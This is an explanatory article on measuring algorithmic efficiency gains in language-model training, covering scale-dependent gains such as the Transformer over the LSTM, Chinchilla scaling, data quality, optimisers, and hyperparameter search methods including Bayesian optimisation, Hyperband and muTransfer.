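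They then compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the dominant design for language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the LSTM would need 21.7 times as much compute as the Transformer, but it needed only 7.9 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern design depend on one another, so removing one does more harm than its absence did in the older design. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

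The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 7.9 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 5.9. For the four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55, but the combined gain is 1.33 from the fitted curves and 2.7 from individual runs. Wu's figures for KataGo show the opposite, with a total saving well above the product of his separate factors. Separately measured improvements are therefore a poor guide to their combined effect.

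Three important changes were hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other studies. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only some of their weights on each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these, the total efficiency gain at small scale is about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain reported by Ho and colleagues is about 290 times larger.

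### LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes

To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models at many sizes on the same text. The families were LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights, modern Transformers with up to 29 million, and "retro" Transformers with the four older parts, also with up to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family and then fitted a scaling law, assuming that no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.9.

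The removable loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer, C^(−0.089) for the retro Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the extrapolated gain is about 77-fold.

By the formula above, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 48, but the modern Transformer's gain over the retro one by less than two. Replacing SGD with AdamW also left the exponent almost unchanged. Most of the innovations tested therefore behave roughly like the first method in the example, while the Transformer behaves like the second.

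### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any added compute to enlarge the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow about equally. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

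Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction is worth from Hoffmann's fitted formula,

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

At 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion weights, trained on 75 billion tokens. Under the formula, the limit on model size adds only 0.06 to the loss, but the limit on training text adds 0.37. The best split under the formula is about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens, where model size adds 0.14 and training text adds 0.17. With this split, a developer could match the loss from Kaplan's rule using about a seventh of the compute.

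Correcting Kaplan's rule yields only a 1.1-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP and a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20, so people who trained small models lost almost nothing by following it. Ho and colleagues put the gain at two- to fourfold for the frontier models of their time. Adopting the correction requires no extra resources, so in one sense it is a pure idea, but it is worth having only on large runs. Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models in the original experiments. How much compute the correction saved in practice is unclear, because many developers never said which rule they followed.

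### A 3,360-fold gain, or a 20-fold one

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results for a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
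| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose gains grow with scale make up 88% of the total gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the same methods together improve efficiency only about 20 times. Moore's law would have made hardware about 32 times more efficient over ten years, so researchers who stayed at that scale gained more from better chips than from better methods.

Even a researcher with only 10^16 FLOP gets the 20-fold gain, which is 37% of the full 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The other 63% appears only when the runs grow, but it also requires the new methods, since someone who had kept scaling LSTMs would have gained no efficiency. The 88% therefore should not be read as the share that compute produced.

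Both sides of the 2018 exchange can cite this result. On these figures, matching a well-scaled Transformer of 2023 with an LSTM would take about 1,300 times as much compute, or five years of growth at the 4.1-fold annual rate for notable models. That is a large gain from two ideas, but they did not make compute less valuable, as a simple substitute would have. A commenter on Kythe's post had argued that engineering can substitute for machines up to a point, whereas with the Transformer, having more machines made the engineering more valuable.

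### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

When an efficiency gain grows with scale, it is hard to say how fast methods are improving, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. If a developer discovers nothing new and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, which amounts to no progress.

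Both measurements are correct. The method has not changed, but the LSTM it is compared with becomes a worse choice as compute increases. Extrapolating the 63% would mean predicting that LSTMs will keep falling behind, which is not useful to a laboratory that stopped using them years ago.

This also makes effective compute a less useful measure. If some gains in algorithmic efficiency appear only because physical compute grew, then holding compute fixed would slow those gains too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress more than people expect if they assume that efficiency keeps improving on its own.

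### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest experiments used about five orders of magnitude less compute than the budget for which Gundlach and colleagues report the 3,360-fold gain. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is widened or narrowed by 25%, with the losses at 10^16 FLOP kept at their measured values, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficient of the fitted curve is held fixed instead, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. Forethought and Epoch AI discuss earlier figures from the same project, which exceed 20,000 at somewhat larger budgets. The claim that most of the gain depends on scale held under the variations Gundlach and colleagues tried, so it is much better supported than the 3,360 figure.

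The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate carefully, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent. Similarly, SGD had seemed unsuitable for Transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap with AdamW. On the other hand, the training sequences were only 128 tokens long. Ho and colleagues point out that Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts, so training on short sequences could understate that advantage.

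Treating mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain is also doubtful. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. If either is right, even more of the progress depended on scale. The experiments also held the text fixed, covered nothing after 2023, and left out the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model.

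### Estimates from the models people actually trained

Ho and colleagues had instead compared 231 published language models from 2012 to 2023. They used a formula like Hoffmann's but multiplied model size (N) and the amount of training text (D) by factors that grow exponentially with the date, so that a newer model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text. In their best fit, the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

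Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation of such rates from 2014 to 2023, and their data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it would account for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. A second calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over different orders of adding them, attributes 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

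The two studies disagree most about the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its gain at 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46) for a budget of 10^25 FLOP, and almost the same for 10^22. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 1,300 at 10^22. They also credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60, but that figure comes from an older comparison on a translation task. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, the Transformer cuts the removable loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain can grow only a little. Ho and colleagues also tried equations whose exponents change over time, and these predicted unseen models nearly as well as the main one, so the historical data could not settle whether gains grow with scale.

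Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much text and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, a problem that also affects the figures of Mertens and colleagues. Progress in methods looks too slow if developers with the best methods also use the most text, and too fast if good methods let them use less. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on which pattern developers followed.

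Whitfill does not settle whether the published rate of progress is too high or too low, but gives one piece of evidence that it is too high. Experiments with a fixed method put the exponent on the amount of text at about 0.37, while the historical regression put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is another coefficient divided by this exponent, so the published rate could be nine times too high. Taken literally, dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the small models in their data.

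Most newer estimates of the rate of efficiency gains are higher, though their uncertainty intervals overlap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects them, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Shah co-authored, provides a third.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
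| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing compute | 2.1-fold | very wide |

Several of these studies pick a level of performance and track the least compute used to reach it over time. This can produce absurd results when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with perhaps a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement repeated every month, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

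The measured rate of progress also depends on the chosen accuracy level. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy in image classification halved every 7.7 months, while the compute for 88% halved every 0.67 months. The 44-fold ImageNet saving was measured at the easy end of this range. Progress might be faster at a hard target because new methods help most on large runs, or it might only appear faster by chance, because few models, all recent, have reached that target.

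### How much of the gain is better data

Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year when later training stages are included. At that rate, it would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are Transformers, and DeepSeek's changes to the design don't look large enough to account for that gain. Gains that grow with scale may explain part of the difference. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that people label all progress that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic, when most of it comes from better training data.

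Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models with all 49 combinations. They also trained models at several budgets up to 10^19 FLOP. Because losses on different texts are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

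Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the change of text accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. The 2019 text was a small set of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text comes from a far larger web crawl, keeping only the pages that a trained classifier scores as likely to improve a model.

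These gains don't multiply cleanly either. Patel and Han found that the effects of recipe and text on test scores are mostly additive. But they estimate that the two together improved compute efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44.

Patel and Han's rate is about half of Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate. They expect larger runs to show bigger gains from some recipes. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what most model research achieved. Larger models tend to break during training or run out of memory, and many changes since 2019 were meant to prevent this. A method that makes a huge run possible shows no gain on a small one. OpenAI made a similar point in 2018 when it explained why its largest runs had become worthwhile.

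The gains from data may instead shrink with scale. Bad text does less harm to a large model, which has more capacity to spare, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at small training budgets but hurts at large enough ones. So a frontier run could gain less than 12-fold from data and more than 3.7-fold from recipes.

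Whatever its exact share of the gains, better data weakens the view that efficiency came mainly from running a few old ideas on more machines. As Epoch AI points out, capabilities rose in the past year without much growth in training compute, which fits an explanation based on data better than one based on scale.

### Optimisers, whose gains shrink

Papers regularly report that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. To test whether such speed-ups remain in a fair comparison, Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned each optimiser's settings separately, because settings that suit one can be poor for another. They judged the results only at the end of training, because the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate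 falls.

Much of the advantage claimed for new optimisers came from comparing them with poorly tuned baselines. Adjusting only the learning rate in a commonly used AdamW recipe could make it twice as fast, matching the largest speedups claimed for new optimisers. The fastest new optimisers, including Muon, were still 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, so here f(C) falls as models grow.

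This result doesn't prove that the gain disappears at frontier scale. Moonshot's researchers reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW in their scaling experiments. The two teams tuned their baselines differently, so a reader can't tell from the reported gains how much of the disagreement comes from scale.

AlgoPerf, a competition run by the industry body MLCommons, compares training algorithms under explicit tuning rules. The organisers time each entry on the same hardware over a set of tasks, such as image classification, speech recognition and translation. In one division every entry gets the same limited budget for tuning, and in the other it gets none. The first winner with tuning, Distributed Shampoo, trained networks about 28% faster on average than the organisers' baseline. This is a real improvement because it held across tasks that entrants could not tune for individually.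 But the tasks have fixed sizes, so the results provide little evidence on whether the gain grows with scale.

Researchers can therefore overestimate or underestimate a method if they test it only at small scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describes many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Methods like the Transformer carry the opposite risk, because a small test may show only a modest gain. Forethought argues that more compute makes such methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly on today's machines that somebody would soon find it.

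That supports Bob, the imaginary researcher who thinks the field is short of experiments. Alice could reply that researchers rarely need the full-sized run to choose a method, because they can train models at several small sizes and extend the curve to larger ones. This often works, but Kaplan's rule came from such curves, and its error hardly mattered at the sizes where they were measured.

### Reinforcement learning

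The scaling laws above describe prediction of text, and much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied how this stage scales in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve,

score = R + (A − R)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where R is the score before this training, A the ceiling that the method approaches, M the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B the steepness of the rise.

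Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 and took little extra compute. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly training approached the ceiling. A method could also lead early and then level off below a slower one, so comparing only short runs could favor the method with the lower ceiling.

A higher ceiling is an extreme case of a gain that grows with scale. No amount of compute lets the old method reach a target above its ceiling, and Gundlach and colleagues note that f(C) has no finite value there. A fix that takes little compute then achieves something that more machines could not, though getting the benefit still takes a long training run.

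It is less certain whether reinforcement learning as a whole gives larger gains on larger models. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce the successes, and small models seem to level off sooner. But nobody has published a curve of its compute-equivalent gain like the one for the Transformer, and measuring one would be difficult because several earlier training stages also affect the result.

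Khatri and colleagues combined the choices that worked best and used the early part of a run to predict its later scores. The prediction held on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory could therefore compare methods on shorter runs, as long as it fits the whole curve instead of picking the method that scores best early on. Khatri and colleagues needed more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out which choices mattered.

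## Hyperparameter search: the methods and what each saves

Kythe also cited researchers' continued use of grid search to choose hyperparameters, when better methods existed, as evidence that compute was plentiful. A search can waste compute by running too many trials, or by making each trial longer or larger than necessary. Random search and Bayesian optimisation reduce the number of trials, and early stopping shortens the bad ones. For the largest models even these savings are too small, so researchers search on small models and transfer the settings to the large ones.

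### Grids and random search

A grid search that tries four values for each setting needs 16 trials for two settings, 256 for four and 16,384 for seven. Many of these trials are near-repeats. If only the learning rate matters, the 16,384 trials test just four learning rates, 4,096 times each.

Random search draws a new value for every setting in each trial, from ranges the researcher picks. Nine trials therefore test nine learning rates, whereas a three-by-three grid tests three. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared random search with grid search on eight small image tasks, most of them variations on recognising handwritten digits. An earlier team had tuned networks for these tasks with grids that averaged 100 trials. Random searches of eight trials, over seven settings, did as well or better. When they widened the search to nine settings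 by adding ways to preprocess the images, many of which made results worse, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 trials, it found better networks than the narrower search had.

To explain this, they fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate how much each setting mattered. On any one task, between one and four of the seven settings accounted for most of the variation in results. The learning rate always mattered, but which other settings mattered varied by task, so a researcher could not have known in advance which ones to include in a small grid.

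If good combinations fill 1% of the search range, the chance that at least one of T random trials hits one is 1 − 0.99^T, which is 63% for 100 trials and 95% for 300. Adding a setting that doesn't affect the results leaves these odds unchanged, but it quadruples the number of trials in a grid search that tries four values per setting. If the setting does matter, good combinations fill a smaller share of the range, so random search needs more trials too.

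Random search is as easy to program and to run on many machines as grid search, so engineering effort can't explain why people kept using large grids. Either they had enough compute and time, or they were following habit.

Random search had less of an advantage over experts who combined grid search with their own judgement than over grid search alone. On a harder problem with 32 hyperparameters, it matched the experts on four of seven data sets and beat them on one.

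### Bayesian optimisation, with one step worked out

Random search ignores the results of earlier trials. Bayesian optimisation, the method DeepMind used on AlphaGo, fits a model to those results and uses it to choose the next trial. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores of all possible settings as jointly normally distributed, with similar settings likely to have similar scores. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research group, measures the similarity of two settings x and x′ by

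k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2),

which is 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let f be the list of scores so far, K the table of similarities among the settings already tried, and k the list of similarities between those settings and a new one. The predicted score of the new setting, μ, and the variance of that prediction, σ², are

μ = k K⁻¹ f

σ² = 1 − k K⁻¹ kᵀ.

The prediction is a weighted sum of past scores, in which nearby trials count most. The uncertainty σ is zero at settings already tried and rises towards 1 far from all of them.

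A second formula turns the prediction into a choice. The expected improvement is the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero. If f* is the best score and z = (μ − f*)/σ,

expected improvement = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose x counts how many times we have doubled the learning rate from 0.001, and that higher scores are better. Two trials have finished, with a score of 0 at x = 0 and a score of 1 at x = 2. Consider x = 3, a learning rate of 0.008. Its similarity to the first trial is exp(−4.5) = 0.011 and to the second exp(−0.5) = 0.607, while the two trials have a similarity to each other of exp(−2) = 0.135. Inverting K gives the first trial a weight of −0.138 and the second 1.019, so

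μ = 0.011 × (−0.138) + 0.607 × 1.019 = 0.62.

The second formula gives σ = 0.79. Then z = (0.62 − 1)/0.79 = −0.48, and the expected improvement is −0.38 × 0.314 + 0.79 × 0.355 = 0.16. The table compares four candidates.

| x | Learning rate | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 0.0057 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
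| 4 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Of these, the next trial should use 0.008. The model predicts a higher score for 0.0057, but that setting is so close to one already tried that it is unlikely to score much better. After the trial, the new score goes into f and the calculation starts again.

Real training is noisy, so the same settings give slightly different scores each time. The usual remedy is to add the noise variance to the diagonal of K, so that the model no longer has to pass exactly through every past score. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (Nguyen, Schulze and Osborne, 2019) also sets f* to the highest predicted score instead of the highest observed one, which may be high by chance.

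### The measured advantage over random search

The Black-Box Optimization Challenge of 2020 measured how many trials such methods save. Entrants wrote programs that proposed settings for standard machine-learning models, such as decision trees and small neural networks, on 60 problems the entrants had not seen. Each program had 128 trials, in 16 rounds of eight. A score of 0 was about as good as one random guess, and 100 was the best result known. In *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) calculated how many random trials would have matched each score.

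| Method | Score after 128 trials | Random trials needed to match it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's winning entry | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121-fold |
| NVIDIA's entry | 92.9 | 12,089 | 94-fold |
| TuRBO, a free package | 88.9 | 2,756 | 22-fold |
| Scikit-Optimize, a free package | 88.1 | 2,114 | 17-fold |
| Hyperopt, a free package | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7-fold |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | none |

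NVIDIA's team took half of its suggestions from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize. TuRBO alone had a median score as high as NVIDIA's, so mixing the two probably helped in the occasional search where one of them got stuck. Anyone who could install two free programs and alternate between them could therefore get a saving of more than 90-fold.

The 121-fold figure depends on how good a result the user wants. Random search finds decent settings quickly but excellent ones very slowly, so the saving is modest if the user needs only an adequate score. The problems were also small enough to run on ordinary processors, with half an hour for each search. The organisers hoped the contest would show decisively that these methods beat random and grid search, but this is unlikely to have affected the scores because the problems were hidden and the runs were repeated.

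A survey of authors at two leading machine-learning conferences prompted their work. It largely confirms Kythe's impression that hardly anyone used the better methods. The survey found that 80% of the papers at NeurIPS 2019 and 88% of those at ICLR 2020 involved tuning hyperparameters, but only 7% and 6% used anything other than manual, random or grid search.

Turner and colleagues also reran the entries with the settings' real names visible. An entry could then match a setting to one it had tuned on an earlier problem and start from the value that had worked there. Entries written to do this improved a lot, which suggests that results from one problem can replace trials on another.

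### Stopping bad trials early

Many settings look bad long before training ends, so Hyperband starts many random settings and repeatedly drops the worst. In the simplest version, a researcher trains 64 settings for 1/64 of a full run each, which together uses as much compute as one full run. The best 32 continue until their total training has doubled, then the best 16 continue until it has doubled again, and so on until a single setting completes its run. Each of the six later stages uses half a full run of compute, so the whole search uses the compute of four full runs instead of the 64 needed to train every setting fully.

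The saving disappears if the best setting starts slowly. A low learning rate often looks worse at first and better at the end, and a strict early cut would remove it. Hyperband guards against this by repeating the procedure with cuts of different strictness, including one round in which every setting trains to the end.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that early stopping is riskier in reinforcement learning because scores fluctuate unpredictably during training. Savings would also help most there, since a single run on the Atari game Breakout took about 75 hours on a group of GPUs. Their method uses the Gaussian process to predict the score at any point in training, then picks the trial with the highest expected improvement per unit of training time. In the worked example, if the trial at 0.008 took twice as long as the one at 0.0057, its expected improvement per unit of time would drop to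 0.08, and the method would pick 0.0057 first.

### When one trial costs as much as the final run

Even the best of these methods takes far too much compute if each trial is a full training run. The winning entry in the 2020 challenge used 128 trials, and the early-stopping example uses as much compute as four full runs. Laboratories will not train their largest models four times to choose a learning rate, so they have to make the trials small.

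If each trial uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, 300 trials use 30% as much compute as the final run. The laboratory could instead use that compute to make the final run longer, which would reduce the removable error by 1.3% under the scaling law in the first section, with b = 0.05. The search is worthwhile if better settings reduce the error by more than that. In one comparison of optimisers, correcting a badly chosen learning rate doubled training speed, which would reduce the removable error by 3.4%.

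The best settings for a small model are usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that widening an image network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer changed its best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten. The largest network trained very badly, if at all, at the rate that suited the smallest.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all n units in the layer before. The weights start out random, so the signals largely cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of n. Training updates all push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up and grow in proportion to n. With Adam, on which AdamW is based, every weight moves by about the same amount at each step, so doubling the network's width doubles how much a step of the same size changes the sum.

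The method, called muTransfer, adjusts each kind of layer separately. The input layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, has no such growing sum, so it would hardly learn if the learning rate were lowered for the whole network.

| Weights | Variance of the starting values | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | independent of width | independent of width |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
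| Output layer | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n |

In ordinary practice, the output layer's variance is proportional to 1/n and every layer has the same learning rate. In a Transformer, muTransfer also changes the scaling of the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. With these rules, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network widens, so a researcher can tune a narrow network and copy the result to a wider one.

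A controlled test on translation compared two kinds of hyperparameter search that used the same compute. One tried five settings on the full network, and the other tried 64 settings on a version a quarter as wide. Over repeated searches, the narrow version gave a better median result and far fewer poor outcomes. Copying settings from the narrow network to the full one without the scaling rules made training fail.

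### What tuning cost for GPT-3

The largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The small stand-in had about 40 million weights and was 256 units wide instead of 4,096. Under the scaling rule, a learning rate of 0.006 for the stand-in's hidden layers becomes 0.006/16, or 0.000375, in the large model, which is 16 times as wide.

The team ran 467 random trials on the stand-in, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion. The final model trained on 300 billion. Since training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, the search cost

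(0.04 × 4 × 350 + 0.04 × 16 × 117) / (6.7 × 300) = 0.065

of the final run, which *Tensor Programs V* gives as 7%. A short trial cost less than a ten-thousandth of the final run. This made it easy to tolerate failures, and 101 of the 467 trials broke down before finishing.

The tuned model did better on most tests than the published GPT-3 of the same size, and about as well as the version with 13 billion weights, which is about twice the size. We can't tell from these runs how much of the improvement came from tuning, because the new model also encoded word positions differently and used 32-bit numbers, after training had failed with 16-bit ones. The team retrained the original model as a fairer baseline, but then discovered that it still used the old position encoding by mistake.

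Hyperparameter search takes a smaller share of total compute as the final model grows, because the small stand-in model used for the trials can stay the same size. For BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, 256 trials on a stand-in with 13 million weights used as much compute as training the final model once. The same search also supplied the settings for the smaller BERT-base.

Some settings don't carry over, including dropout and weight decay when they are used to prevent memorising, because the right amount depends on how much data there is. It is also unclear why the method works so well. The small model has to be large enough that its best settings match the large model's, yet still perform much worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. The experiments show that such sizes exist, but the researchers could not explain why.

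### Formulas for the best settings

Another approach is to run a very large search once and fit a formula to the results, so that others can skip the search. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, proposed the best-known formula of this kind, called Step Law after the Chinese company StepFun, where most of them worked. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens,

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

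best batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571,

with the batch size in tokens. A model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens should have a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Doubling the text raises the learning rate by 24% and the batch size by 49%, while doubling the model cuts the learning rate by 39%.

Fitting the formula took 3,700 training runs and nearly a million hours on NVIDIA's H800 processors, at a cost of more than $1 million. The runs were grid searches, which are reasonable with only two settings, and they also showed how the loss varied across the whole grid. The loss had a single low region with a wide, nearly flat floor, so a formula can be slightly wrong without raising the loss much.

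Li and colleagues tested their formula on the largest case, a billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, which they had left out of the fit. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best of 120 runs, whereas earlier formulas missed by 0.37% to 0.95%. Closing even a 0.09% gap can take several per cent more compute. If the loss is around 2.3, as in one of their experiments, that gap is about 0.002.

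Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, found that the best learning rate for larger training runs was higher than a simple power law fitted to smaller runs predicted. They trained models with 22 to 707 million weights on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The pattern was more regular when they measured how far each step changed the weights' direction and ignored changes in their overall size. Normalisation layers cancel out the overall size, so for most weights only the direction affects the output.

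They tested both approaches on the 707-million-weight model by predicting its best settings for 100 billion tokens from shorter runs. Making up for the error in the predicted settings would have taken 17% more training compute with the ordinary learning rate and 1.2% more with the direction-based measure. The shorter runs used 13% of the compute of a full-length search. Since a full-length search over their ten learning rates takes ten final runs, the shorter runs used as much compute as 1.3 final runs. This is over four times the 30% budget above, because the trials used the full-sized model. Predicting from smaller models took 21% of the compute of a full-length search, and making up for the error would have taken 2.2% more training compute.

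Other recent work tries to explain the formulas or repair them:

- *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) calls Step Law and muTransfer complementary, since the rules behind muTransfer describe how the best learning rate changes with width, and Step Law adds the effect of the amount of text.
- *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) notes that the effect of the amount of text still has little theory behind it, and that most of what people know comes from experiments.
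- *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives some of the observed rules for a model of fixed size, such as a learning rate that grows with the square root of the batch size. When learning rate, batch size and momentum (which carries part of each correction over into the next step) all vary together, many combinations turn out to be nearly as good as the best.
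- *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a loss formula that counts training steps and batch size separately, because an existing formula implies that the best batch contains a single example, which contradicts experiments with AdamW.

A laboratory that uses a formula outside the range of the runs it was fitted to is still extrapolating. Kaplan's rule for model size showed that an error that hardly matters in small runs can waste a lot of compute in large ones.

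### When better tuning looks like a better idea

Poor tuning can also mislead people about which ideas work. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined several language model designs, each reported as an improvement on the last. They tuned all of them with a large automatic search based on Gaussian processes and expected improvement. The standard LSTM, a design from the 1990s, then beat the newer ones. The reported progress had come largely from differences in tuning and in how well each team had prevented its network from memorising its training data.

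According to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, several advances on image classification benchmarks also came from configuring existing techniques better rather than from new ways of learning features.

It took a large search to find this out. Anyone who wants to know whether a new design is better has to tune both it and the old one, and a group that can run only a few trials will often get the answer wrong. The result could also support the view that ideas are scarce, since apparently even fewer of the published ideas were real improvements. But it concerned small models. The Transformer, published in the same year, beat the LSTM by a margin that grew with scale, so careful tuning at one size would not have settled which design had more potential.

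### Agents that run the experiments

Language models can now run such searches, and they can rewrite the training program as well as change its settings. In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, an agent starts with one of the record programs from the GPT-2 speed contest and tries to match the next record. Agents at the time struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result is best read as a baseline.

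In March 2026 Karpathy released a program called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. By Karpathy's own measurements, about 700 edits over two days produced some 20 improvements, which also worked on a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. If the search ran on a similar machine, saving 13 minutes per run would make up for the two days of searching only after about 220 runs, though it would take far fewer runs on a larger model.

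Other researchers then used autoresearch to compare agents with classical search. When both could change only a fixed list of settings, the classical methods did better. An agent that could also edit the code came much closer to their results, because it could try changes outside the list. Agents therefore seem more useful for widening a search than for choosing values within it.

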